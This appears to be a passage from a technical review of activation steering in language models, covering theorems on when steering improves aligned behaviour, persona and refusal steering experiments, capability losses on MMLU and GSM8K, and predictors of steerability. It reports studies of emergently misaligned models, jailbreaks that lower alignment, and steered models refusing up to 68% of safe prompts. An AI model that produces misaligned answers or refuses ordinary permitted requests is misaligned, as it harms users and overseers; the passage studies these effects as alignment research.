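*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* provides much more data on this shape. It treats steering as a change in the model's prior odds for a persona, and worked examples in the prompt as evidence for that persona. The data set fixes the persona's "Yes" or "No" answer to each question in advance, so the labels do not depend on steering. Each question has only one pair of answers, so the result for the worst pair is the same as the mean.

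The persona's answer is "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half, so a fixed shift could not help on both halves. Since steering made the persona's answers more probable overall, the later layers presumably turned the steering vector into different shifts for different questions.

For each persona, the researchers fitted four constants to 725 average probabilities, from 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths, and then predicted the probabilities at strengths they had left out. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98, averaged over five personas. It was also 0.98 in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B, but only 0.87 for traits that the model already tended to show. A high correlation was easier to reach because the model adopted the personas after relatively few examples, so many of the probabilities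 were close to 1. Even so, predicting probabilities at unseen steering strengths with four constants is good evidence that the average log odds respond almost linearly.

Each of the 725 values is an average over 100 random prompts, and according to the paper, its formula fits averages better than raw data. An average could rise even if steering had the opposite of the intended effect on many individual questions. Steering worked well only at one or a few layers and had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini. At very large coefficients, the answers moved towards an even split between "Yes" and "No", even after many examples of the persona.

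*Why Steering Works* (2026) finds a similar pattern. It describes the response to steering as a linear gain in log odds multiplied by a factor that decays as steering pushes the hidden state outside the region the model normally uses. For small steering coefficients the factor is close to 1, so the response is nearly linear. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their own predictions, including the S-shaped rise of a concept's total probability, on eleven models ranging from a small GPT to modern systems.

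### Comparing whole answers

All of the token measurements above stop at a single step, although alignment usually depends on the whole answer. Nadaf compared complete answers in the study of emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 14B Instruct. For each prompt, Nadaf selected one misaligned and one aligned continuation of similar length and calculated

log-probability margin = log P(misaligned continuation) − log P(aligned continuation)

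A higher value means a stronger preference for the misaligned text. This margin is a difference between log-probabilities, not the Δ of Theorem 1. Both continuations came from the same pool, which Nadaf sampled from three models already fine-tuned to be misaligned. A judge model labelled the continuations, so the labels did not come from the steering under test. Because both continuations came from one pool, the comparison did not simply measure the difference between two models' writing styles.

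Without steering, the margin averaged −79 over 195 pairs, so the aligned continuation was typically e^79 times as probable as the misaligned one. Individual margins ranged from −328 to +133. When Nadaf added a persona vector computed from the original model, the margin rose by 62.9 per unit of dose, where a dose of 1 is a vector as long as a typical hidden state at the layer where it is added. The model stayed coherent only up to a dose of about 0.3, which raised the margin by about 19. A random vector had almost no effect, although Nadaf ran that control on a slightly edited copy of the model.

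The average margin never reached zero while the model was coherent, even though nearly half of its freely written answers were misaligned at a dose of 0.3. Both results can hold because each margin compares one particular aligned answer with one particular misaligned answer, and the model can write many other misaligned answers. Misaligned answers as a group can also become more likely than aligned ones while the aligned answer in the test remains more likely than the misaligned one. The direction in which the margin changes is informative, but a margin of zero does not mark the point at which behaviour switches from aligned to misaligned.

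This measure follows behaviour only loosely. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad data from four domains and, separately, on the same amount of harmless data spread just as widely. The judge rated 26.9% of answers as misaligned after training on the bad data and 1.0% after training on the harmless data. But the log-probability of the misaligned continuations rose by similar amounts, 128 and 115. The aligned continuations also became more probable, and once their change was subtracted, the two margins differed by only about 6.

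The log-probability margin also can't replace the theorem's margin. At the first token, both continuations follow the same text, so the softmax total cancels, leaving only the difference between two logits. From the second token on, the preceding texts differ and the totals no longer cancel, so a change in the margin reflects all of steering's effects on the probabilities along both continuations.

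### A direct test

A direct test of the condition would need labels that do not depend on steering, a result for the worst pair, and queries that were not used to make the vector. Parts of such a test already exist. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* records the logit of a matching answer token minus that of a non-matching one, with and without steering, and Gadgil and colleagues fitted a slope for each question to the same kind of data. Both use a single pair of answers per question, so neither tests whether a shift can separate many tokens at once.

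For free-form answers, the test could run as follows.

1. Before any steering, collect the tokens most likely to begin an answer to each query, including queries with a safety prompt and with a jailbreak so that both kinds of answer appear. Sample many completions from each token and have a judge label them. Keep the tokens whose completions are nearly always aligned or nearly always misaligned, and report how much probability the ambiguous ones, such as "I", carry.
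2. Compute the vector on one set of queries, choose the layers and the coefficient on a second, and test on a third.
3. For each test query, record how much steering changes the logit of every labelled token. Subtract the largest gain among misaligned tokens from the smallest gain among aligned ones. This is the lead of the worst pair, and the condition holds for these tokens if it is positive.
4. Repeat the test with random vectors of the same length and with shuffled labels.

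The worst pair becomes more extreme as the lists get longer, so the report should also give a low quantile, such as the lead that 95% of pairs exceed. Two groups of 40 tokens form 1,600 pairs, and a single rare token could sharply lower the minimum while hardly affecting behaviour. The most useful summary would be the share of held-out queries whose worst pair has a positive lead at each coefficient. If the mean lead were positive on nearly every query but the worst pair's lead were usually negative, small pushes would probably still help, but Theorem 1 would not explain why.

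The experimenter should also compare the bound with behaviour one query at a time, by sampling many answers to each query instead of averaging one greedy answer over 100 queries. Steering can change how an answer continues after its first token, so the judge would also have to label a sample of steered completions. The logit measurements take little compute, since each needs only one run of the model with steering and one without. All of Wolf and colleagues' experiments together took no more than four hours on two GPUs, so testing hundreds of instructions instead of three would be feasible.

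## Misclassified answers, strong steering and the cost to other abilities

Theorem 1 no longer applies if a few misaligned tokens break the margin condition. Wolf and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee (their Theorem 3) that still holds with misaligned answers on the wrong side, provided the model is unlikely to give them before steering and the steering coefficient doesn't exceed a limit. The normalisation of the last hidden state and the damage to the model's other abilities also restrict how strongly an engineer can steer it.

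### Answers on the wrong side

The theorem sets aside the misclassified answers, meaning the misaligned tokens that break the condition, and requires a margin of Δ for all the others. Two numbers describe the exceptions:

- δ limits their probability. Before steering, the misclassified tokens together have less than δ times the probability of the aligned tokens. (This δ is unrelated to the shift, δr.)
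- M limits their depth. Per unit of shift, no misclassified token's logit gains more than M on any aligned token's logit.

These numbers appear in Assumption 4, which defines M for the whole shift. But the proof multiplies M by the length of the shift, so M has to be a rate per unit of length.

As the shift grows, the ordinary misaligned tokens lose ground to the aligned ones, as in Theorem 1. The misclassified tokens may gain ground, but their weight is never more than δ·exp(M|δr|) times that of the aligned tokens. This lowers B by at most twice that amount. With the factor of ½ that the printed theorem again leaves out, the result is

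B ≥ tanh(Δλr_e / 2 + arctanh B₀) − 2δ·exp(Mλr_e)

The second term stays below a chosen ε only while

r_e < log(ε / 2δ) / (Mλ)

Wolf and colleagues expect δ to be very small, because a model gives nearly all the probability to a few tokens and the shift only has to classify those correctly. This argument is good when steering is weak but helps less when it is strong, because the penalty grows exponentially with the coefficient while the permitted range grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

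The effect appears in the four-token example if 0.001 of probability moves from "Here" to a fifth token, "Absolutely". This token is misaligned, and its logit rises by 1.5 per unit of shift.

| Length of shift | B with four tokens | B with five tokens | Probability of "Absolutely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 16% |
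| 10 | 1.00 | −0.75 | 88% |

The extra token has little effect up to a length of 2. B peaks at about 0.73 near a length of 4 and returns to zero at about 7.3. From about 8.8 onward, it is worse than with no steering.

Here δ is 0.001/0.25, or 0.004, and M is 1, because "Absolutely" gains 1.0 per unit on "I". For ε = 0.1, the permitted range ends at a length of 2.5. At that length, the theorem guarantees that B is at least 0.22, and its true value is 0.55. No shift length gives a guarantee above about 0.33. If "Absolutely" were a thousand times rarer, with a probability of one in a million, the range would end at 9.4.

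Corollary 1, under which B can come arbitrarily close to 1, therefore fails if there is even one very improbable exception of this kind. Without normalisation, whichever of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary has the fastest-rising logit eventually takes almost all the probability, however rare it was at first. B approaches 1 only if that token is aligned.

Theorem 3 also gives no useful bound when misclassified answers are common. In the earlier reworded request, where the logit of "Here" rose by 0.6, the misclassified token was as probable as the two refusing tokens together. This makes δ equal to 1, so the penalty starts at 2 and the bound is below −1, even though a small shift improved the model's behaviour.

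Aligned tokens on the wrong side are less of a problem. One can count a rare refusal on that side as misaligned. This makes the computed B slightly lower than the true B, so any lower bound on the computed B also holds for the true B.

### The ceiling set by normalisation

In the example the shift can be as long as one likes. In most real models it can't, because of the final rescaling mentioned earlier. In the Llama family, this step replaces a hidden state h of d numbers with

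√d × h / |h|

and then multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, which the following figures ignore. The rescaled state always has length √d, or about 72 for the 5,120 numbers of Llama 2 13B. Two vectors of that length can't be more than 143 apart, so |δr| can't exceed 143 whatever the coefficient. Theorem 1 remains true for the actual length of the shift, but λr_e can no longer stand in for that length.

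If the steering reaches the last layer as a vector at right angles to h, rescaling their sum to a fixed length makes the component along h smaller as the steering component grows.

| Length of steering vector, relative to h | Share of h that remains | Steering component, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 32% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 99.5% |

At first the steering component grows in proportion to the coefficient, as Assumption 1 requires. By the time the steering vector is three times as long as h, the component has almost stopped growing. Meanwhile the model loses most of h, which carries everything it has computed about the prompt. This loss is useful if the prompt is a jailbreak that favours a misaligned answer, but not if it is an exam question.

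This is why, in the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived (their Proposition 4.1), the logits no longer depend on the prompt. The steering vector outgrows both h and everything the later layers add, so only its direction is left after the final rescaling. (The proof assumes that the engineer steers every position in the text. Some models also subtract the average entry when they normalise, and for those the vector's entries can't all be equal.)

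At that point the same tokens are most probable after every prompt. Only the steering vector and the unembedding matrix determine whether aligned tokens are among them, so increasing the coefficient further won't change this. In a longer answer steered at every position, each token comes from the same distribution regardless of the words before it, so the text is unlikely to make sense.

### Between weak and strong steering

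The useful coefficients lie before this limit. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which has no normalisation, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls as the coefficient grows. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it, so over some range the target tokens gain probability while the others lose it. Where each token peaks depends on the prompt, which suggests that the best coefficient does too.

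The target concept as a whole keeps gaining probability, along the S-shaped curve described earlier. This result depends on the simplified model, where the token that rises fastest always belongs to the target concept, so a case like "Absolutely" cannot occur. Concepts that contain neither the fastest-rising nor the fastest-falling tokens eventually lose all their probability. (In the paper's prose, these concepts return to their original probability, but in the theorem's formula their probability goes to zero.) The theory of Park and colleagues instead predicts that steering does not affect unrelated concepts.

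For the overall damage, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. For small coefficients they proved that

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × (average variance of M(z)) × r_e²

where M(z) is the change in a token's logit per unit of steering, up to a constant shared by all tokens. (It is not the M of Theorem 3.) The variance is over the tokens the model might produce next, and the average is over contexts. A vector that moved all the probable logits equally would cost nothing, but it would also change nothing. With a variance of 0.18, as in the four-token example, a coefficient of 0.5 adds about 0.02 to the cross-entropy and a coefficient of 1 adds 0.09.

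There is no term proportional to r_e because the simplified model has learned its training data perfectly, so its cross-entropy is already at a minimum, where the slope is zero. A model that hasn't learned its data perfectly may have a small slope at zero steering, and slight steering in the right direction would then lower its cross-entropy. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that "steering necessarily degrades global performance" is therefore too strong for real models.

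They tested the predictions on eleven models, with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters, and 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. The results were clearest for cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text. In every model, it rose as steering moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off under strong steering, as expected if the output stops depending on the prompt. Scores on the MMLU exam questions also fell as steering towards "evil" became stronger.

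The results for single tokens were good in middle and late layers, where the probability of most plotted tokens rose and then fell. In early layers, the tokens that came to dominate were often only weakly related to the concept. The plots show only the eight tokens that were most probable at a very high coefficient, so they give little information about the rest of the vocabulary.

The prediction of an S-shaped curve for a whole concept held up less well. For each coefficient, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and asked a judge model whether the concept was present. In their appendix, they describe the prediction as "more often true than false". The curves were erratic for early layers and messier for lying than for joy, and Llama 2 was less consistent than other models. At some coefficients the most probable token was a full stop or a dash, and the text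 degenerated.

Some curves dipped before rising again. For Gemma 3 1B steered towards "evil", this was largely because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil at low coefficients. Stricter instructions removed most of the false early rise. The judge's original instructions were also to accept any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a high score on this measure doesn't mean that the answer is usable.

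*Why Steering Works* measures preference and utility separately. For each query, it uses one answer that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. Preference is the log odds of the first answer against the second, and utility is the log odds of either answer against everything else the model might write. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference rose in a straight line as the steering coefficient increased, then bent and flattened. Utility was highest near a coefficient of zero and fell on both sides. Scaling up the weight changes from fine-tuning gave similar curves, so the trade-off isn't unique to steering vectors. The utility measure is rough, though, because it also falls if the model switches to a third answer that is just as good.

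### Random noise on unrelated questions

Wolf and colleagues explain the damage in terms of logits. There is no particular reason to expect a vector for refusing harmful requests to favour the right answer to a question about genetics. They therefore assume that, on unrelated questions, steering changes the logits of the most probable tokens at random (Assumption 3). The changes per unit of shift have a standard deviation of σ.

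Random changes hurt on balance. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 and two wrong answers have 0.2 each. If steering raises the logit of one wrong answer relative to the correct one and lowers the other's by the same amount, the correct answer becomes less likely.

| Change in the two logits | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| ±0.5 | 57% |
| ±1 | 49% |
| ±2 | 29% |

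The wrong answer that rises gains more weight than the other one loses, because the exponential function curves upwards. For small changes the loss is roughly quadratic, so doubling the change from 0.5 to 1 nearly quadruples the loss, from 3 points to 11.

Theorem 2 turns this into an upper bound on the probability of the correct answer:

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) × α(1 − ε) × (1 + (λσβr_e)² / 2)]

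P₀ is the probability before steering, and the theorem considers only the T most probable tokens, whose probabilities sum to 1 − ε. β is the typical size of the wrong answers' gains and losses in units of σ. α measures how evenly the wrong answers' probability is split between those that gain relative to the correct answer and those that lose, and is ½ when the split is even. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T. The exceptions are the questions on which the correct answer gains the most or the least of the T tokens.

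The bound falls quadratically from the start, but even in the best case, with α = ½ and ε = 0, it stays above P₀ until λσβr_e reaches √2 (about 1.4). For the values of λσβ that Wolf and colleagues fitted to their data, it reaches P₀ at a coefficient between 2.1 and 4.3. Below that, the theorem is consistent with steering doing no harm. On a single question, a small amount of steering usually changes the probability of the correct answer linearly, up or down, depending on which wrong answers gain probability. The quadratic loss appears when these linear changes cancel out over many questions.

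### The exam and coding tests

The evidence for a loss at small coefficients is therefore mostly experimental. Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B models with the same vectors as in the behaviour experiments and gave them 100 questions from each of the three MMLU exams used to estimate λ. They recorded the probability of the correct letter relative to the other three. This probability was highest near a coefficient of zero, fell roughly as a parabola on both sides, and approached 25% under strong steering.

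Their theory also predicts the 25% score. If the logit changes are random, the correct letter gains most on a quarter of the questions. Strong steering gives nearly all the probability to whichever letter gains most, so the model is right a quarter of the time. If the output stopped depending on the prompt, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, the model would assign the same probabilities to the letters on every question. It would then also score about 25% on an exam where each letter is correct equally often. Counting how often the model chose each letter could distinguish the two explanations, which the average score can't do.

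To check the noise assumption, Wolf and colleagues measured how far steering moved the logits of the ten most probable tokens for each question, relative to the correct answer's logit. The changes were roughly normally distributed, and their spread grew linearly with the coefficient. Because the average size of a normal variable is about 0.8 standard deviations, the spread can be converted into an estimate of λσβ.

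| Model and vector | Spread per unit of coefficient | Estimate of λσβ |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Pretrained model, not-racist vector | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Pretrained model, harmless vector | 0.1 | 0.08 |

Fitting the bound to the exam results gave a λσβ of 0.33 to 0.66, which Wolf and colleagues consider consistent with the measured range of about 0.1 to 0.4. That seems fair for the chat model. For the pretrained model, even the lowest fitted value is two to four times the measured one, and because the bound contains the square of λσβ, the loss grows 4 to 16 times as fast as expected from the measured noise. Something other than random noise on the top ten tokens probably contributes to the loss.

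The coding test used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with the chat model. Performance again peaked near zero steering and fell on both sides, though not symmetrically, which is useful evidence that steering can harm other abilities. An extension of Theorem 2 is meant to cover such longer answers, but it holds only with probability at least 1 − 2N/T for an answer of N tokens. With T = 10, this bound falls to zero at five tokens, so the theorem doesn't explain the coding result.

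### How much steering a model can afford

Wolf and colleagues argue that weak steering is worthwhile because alignment improves linearly with steering strength while helpfulness falls only quadratically. The slow initial fall in helpfulness is almost automatic, since any smooth curve is flat at its peak. It is harder to establish whether the model's behaviour changes enough before the loss in helpfulness outweighs the gain in alignment.

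In their experiments it did, since B had changed sign by the time the coefficient reached 2.5. With the fitted values of λσβ, the formula multiplies the odds against a correct answer by 1.3 to 2.4 at that coefficient. This would lower a 60% probability of a correct answer to between 53% and 39%. A drop to 53% might be acceptable in a deployed product, but a drop to 39% would not.

Guaranteeing a whole answer takes stronger steering and does more damage to other abilities. Under Theorem 6, a 100-token answer with B₀ at −0.5 needs a coefficient above 2.9 if Δλ is 3 and above about 17 if Δλ is 0.5. At 17, the odds against a correct answer are 17 to 64 times their original value, and the model is more or less guessing. If Δλ is only 0.1 to 0.3, as the token measurements suggested, the required coefficient is between 29 and 87. The guarantee is therefore practical only for behaviours with Δλ near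 the top of the fitted range.

Steering also needs a larger coefficient when B₀ is lower. If a jailbreak brings B₀ down to −0.99 and Δλ = 0.5, it takes a coefficient of about 10.6 just to bring the guaranteed B back to zero. Wolf and colleagues expect the loss of helpfulness to become strong at a coefficient somewhere between 1 and 10.

### Steering refusal in Phi-3 Mini

Steering also harms other abilities when the direction is found in other ways. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. In this case it used 32 out of 24,576 features. The researchers looked at which features were active while the model refused to explain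 how to make a Molotov cocktail, and found one that reliably increased refusals. They then clamped that feature, holding its strength at a fixed value throughout, which in effect adds a multiple of its direction to the hidden state.

| | No steering | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6% | 41% | 68% |
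| MMLU (exam questions) | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65% | 60% | 54% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83% | 70% | 36% |

The increase in refusals of safe prompts is unsurprising, since the method gives the model no information about which prompts are safe. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) cites several other studies that found the same problem. The lower exam and mathematics scores are harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was getting questions wrong, including in subjects unrelated to safety.

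On MMLU, the steered model chose "C" much more often than any other letter. This looks more like an output that depends less and less on the prompt than like fresh noise on each question. The loss also grew faster than quadratically. Quadratic growth from zero would have turned the 10-point loss at a clamp of 10 into a loss of about 15 points at 12, but the actual loss was 33 points. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which only sets an upper limit on how good the model can remain.

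The drop in benchmark scores seems to come from this kind of steering in general rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a feature for Western philosophy, and amplifying it could lower the scores even more than amplifying the refusal feature did. One output falsely stated that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also lowered its MMLU score, from 68% to 59%.

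A plain safety prompt left MMLU at 68% and cut the average success rate of multi-turn jailbreaks from 56% to 29%, compared with 33% for the stronger clamp. It was much weaker on single unsafe prompts, refusing 70% of them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious, which would leave most ordinary questions unaffected.

### Choosing a coefficient under a budget

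The theory offers some help in choosing a coefficient. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose finding the largest coefficient at which the output still depends on the prompt and hasn't collapsed onto a few tokens, then searching smaller coefficients for the one with the strongest effect that keeps cross-entropy within a set limit.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested a similar procedure on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. The steering vectors were differences of means. For each behaviour, Raj first chose the layer where steering up and steering down had the largest combined effect. For each direction, Raj then chose the coefficient between −2 and 2 that had the largest effect while keeping the drop in performance on three benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The drop had to stay within the limit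 even at the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval. Raj then tested these settings unchanged on new questions.

The behavioural effects ranked similarly on the two sets of questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945. The capability limits were less reliable. When the limit allowed a 1-point loss in capability, only 37.5% of the settings that involved any steering passed both the behaviour and capability tests on new data. This share was 72.7% with a 3-point limit and 76.8% with a 5-point limit.

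Some of the failures at 1 point are probably due to statistical noise. Two of the benchmarks had 1,500 new questions each. If steering flips 3% of the answers, equally often for better and for worse, the confidence interval extends about 0.9 points on each side, so a harmless setting would often fail. The small improvement from 3 points to 5 is harder to explain by noise.

Some settings that passed all three benchmarks still made the model worse on other tests. Raj found this by checking the chosen settings on GSM8K and on WikiText-2, a test of ordinary text prediction, neither of which had been used to select them. Raj had measured the behavioural effects on questions with two fixed answers, and these effects carried over unevenly when the models wrote freely.

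## Whether separation inside the model predicts successful steering

Wolf and colleagues assume that a vector that separates texts at an inner layer will produce a shift that separates answers at the output. Studies that compare dozens of behaviours test this assumption indirectly. They measure how well the hidden states of positive and negative examples separate at an inner layer, then check whether behaviours with better separation are easier to steer. This separation differs from the margin condition, which concerns answer vectors and the shift in the last hidden state. The studies measure the output only through the steering score, which in most of them is the change in the logits of two possible answers.

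### Some behaviours are much easier to steer

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, on topics including personality, political views and attitudes to being shut down. They steered with a difference of means and measured steerability much as Gadgil and colleagues later did for single questions, but averaged over each dataset. A dataset's steerability is how fast the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour rises, relative to the other answer's, as the coefficient increases.

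Tan and colleagues also fitted a slope for each question. They call questions with a negative slope anti-steerable, and the margin condition fails for these questions. In several datasets, almost half the questions were anti-steerable, though a dataset's average slope can still be positive.

The labels on the answers were part of the reason. The matching answer was "A" in half of the questions and "B" in the other half, so the vector should not have favoured either letter. Yet in many datasets steering worked much better when the matching answer had one particular letter, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". Suppose each unit of steering raises the logit of the matching answer by 0.5 relative to the other answer, but also raises "A" by 0.8 relative to "B". The slope is then 1.3 when "A" is the matching answer and −0.3 when "B" is. The average slope is 0.5, but steering works against the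 matching answer in half of the questions.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They suggested that a model might not represent some behaviours linearly, or might represent what people consider one behaviour as several. They didn't test either idea, but both imply that the hidden states for a hard-to-steer dataset should differ from those for an easy one.

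### Separation relative to spread

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for this difference in 36 of the datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun expanded the work into a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun used the method of Panickssery and colleagues to compute each steering vector from paired hidden states at layer 13 for 250 questions, and tested it on another 500.

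Braun then projected the hidden states onto the line through the two class means, which runs in the direction of the steering vector. The discriminability index, d′, measures how far apart the classes are on this line:

d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(½ × (variance of positives + variance of negatives))

d′ is the distance between the class means divided by a typical standard deviation within a class. Suppose the means are at +1 and −1. If each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4, and a boundary halfway between the means misclassifies about 2% of normally distributed points. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and the boundary misclassifies 31%.

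Across the 36 datasets, d′ had a statistically significant rank correlation with all three of Braun's measures of success: steerability rank, the average change in the logit difference, and the share of questions for which that difference moved the wrong way. The two classes hardly overlapped along the line in the most steerable datasets and overlapped heavily in the least steerable.

Steering also worked better in datasets where the difference vectors for individual questions pointed in similar directions. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so they partly cancel when their directions differ. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. The answer letter probably accounts for some of the cancellation, since its contribution changes sign depending on whether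 the matching answer is "A" or "B".

Steering still failed on many individual questions when separation was good. About a third of all questions moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. d′ describes a whole dataset, whereas the margin condition has to hold for each query.

Braun also measured the hidden states after the model had read an answer, but steered the model on prompts that stopped just before the answer. The steered hidden states therefore belonged to neither class. A high d′ means that layer 13 distinguishes the two answers once the model has seen them, but for steering to work, the later layers must turn the same direction into a preference for one answer before either has appeared.

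### Separation along other directions

Braun repeated the measurement along directions from two trained classifiers, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Even the least steerable datasets showed little or no overlap along these directions. This might suggest that the model represents these behaviours clearly and that the difference of means misses the right direction.

However, Braun trained each classifier on 1,000 hidden states and then projected those same states onto the direction it learned. With 4,096 dimensions, the counting theorem almost guarantees that some direction separates 1,000 states, however they are labelled. The lack of overlap is therefore weak evidence about the behaviours, and a fair test would use hidden states from new questions.

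The index along the LDA direction also did not correlate significantly with the index along the difference-of-means direction. Braun's thesis nevertheless concludes that separation predicts reliable steering whichever projection is used. The results support the narrower claim that separation predicts reliable steering mainly when it is measured along the direction used for steering.

### Six models and 38 datasets

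In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the comparison to six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of their 38 datasets, 26 cover personas, seven cover safety and five cover truthfulness. They used half of each dataset to compute the vector and its separation, and the other half to measure steerability as Tan and colleagues defined it.

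Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |μ|² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

Here μ is the difference of means, and Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the positive and negative hidden states. The trace, Tr, sums the variances over all dimensions. Like d′, the ratio compares the distance between the classes with the spread inside them, but d′ includes only the spread along the steering direction.

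Suppose the means are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5 along the line between them, so d′ is 4. If the hidden states have one other dimension, also with a standard deviation of 0.5, the SNR is 4. If that other dimension's standard deviation is 3 instead, the SNR drops to 0.22 while d′ remains 4.

Bhattarai and Alhanai treated every combination of dataset and layer as one data point. The table gives the Pearson correlations between SNR and steerability.

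| Model | No controls | Controlling for layer | Controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Controlling for layer tests whether better-separated datasets are easier to steer, while controlling for dataset tests whether steering works better at layers with better separation. With all models combined, the Pearson correlation was 0.74 under either control. The rank correlation was 0.72 when controlling for layer and 0.56 when controlling for dataset, so SNR ranks the layers for a given dataset less well than the Pearson correlation suggests.

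The average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector predicted successful steering nearly as well as SNR. The intrinsic dimension of the differences, an estimate of how many numbers are needed to describe their variation, was a poor predictor.

These correlations are strong, but the evidence is weaker than the number of data points suggests. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so 38 datasets measured at dozens of layers provide far fewer than a thousand independent observations. If the layers added no information, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B would run from about 0.40 to 0.80, which is still clearly positive.

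SNR also doesn't always predict steerability best at the layer where steering works best. In Qwen 3 14B, steerability was highest on average at layer 25, but its correlation with SNR peaked at layer 38. The two layers were much closer together in the Llama and Gemma models.

*Predictable Steering*, by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, reports that d′ reliably identified the best layer for steering on five multiple-choice datasets with Gemma 2 9B. When a dataset had a high d′, the position of a generated token's hidden state on the difference-of-means line also predicted whether steering had succeeded on that example. This could help identify failures on individual questions, which a score for the whole dataset can't reveal.

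### The synthetic test

To investigate why SNR predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial hidden states from known feature directions. One feature was stronger on average in the positive examples than in the negative ones. Between 20 and 120 other features were active in each example, with the same distribution in both classes. They computed a difference-of-means vector from 400 pairs and measured its cosine with the true direction of the feature that differed. Across 6,000 runs, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this cosine, −0.33 with the number of active features, and practically none with how much the features overlapped. They take this as support for the idea that SNR predicts steerability because it indicates whether the vector has recovered the true direction.

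A correlation this high is to be expected from the design. The other features have the same average in both classes, so with unlimited data they would cancel and the difference of means would point exactly along the true direction. Any error comes from having only 400 pairs. For n pairs of independent examples, the squared length of this error averages (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)/n, which gives

cosine with the true direction ≈ 1 / √(1 + 1/(n × SNR))

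where SNR is the value for unlimited data. With 400 pairs, an SNR of 0.01 gives a cosine of about 0.89, and an SNR of 0.001 gives about 0.53.

Sampling error is probably a minor problem for real data. In most of Braun's datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500. A more serious problem is a feature that differs systematically between the classes but is unrelated to the behaviour, such as the length or style of the answers. More data wouldn't remove this difference, which could even raise the SNR by moving the classes further apart. The synthetic test contains no such feature, so it doesn't establish that a high SNR means the vector represents the right concept.

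### Why the correlation might be misleading

Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and Braun's thesis includes the same caveat. A third factor, such as how well the model understands the questions, might produce both clear separation and successful steering.

A more specific concern is that the length of the steering vector affects both steerability and SNR. These studies add a multiple of the raw difference of means, without first scaling it to length 1 as Wolf and colleagues do. A vector twice as long as another in the same direction has roughly twice the steerability, because each unit of the coefficient pushes the model twice as far. The squared length is also the numerator of SNR, so steerability and SNR would show some correlation even if every direction were equally effective per unit of length.

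Swapping the labels in a quarter of the pairs halves the length of the difference of means but, apart from sampling error, doesn't change its direction. SNR falls to less than a quarter of its original value, and steerability falls by about half. Yet doubling the coefficient would restore the original behaviour.

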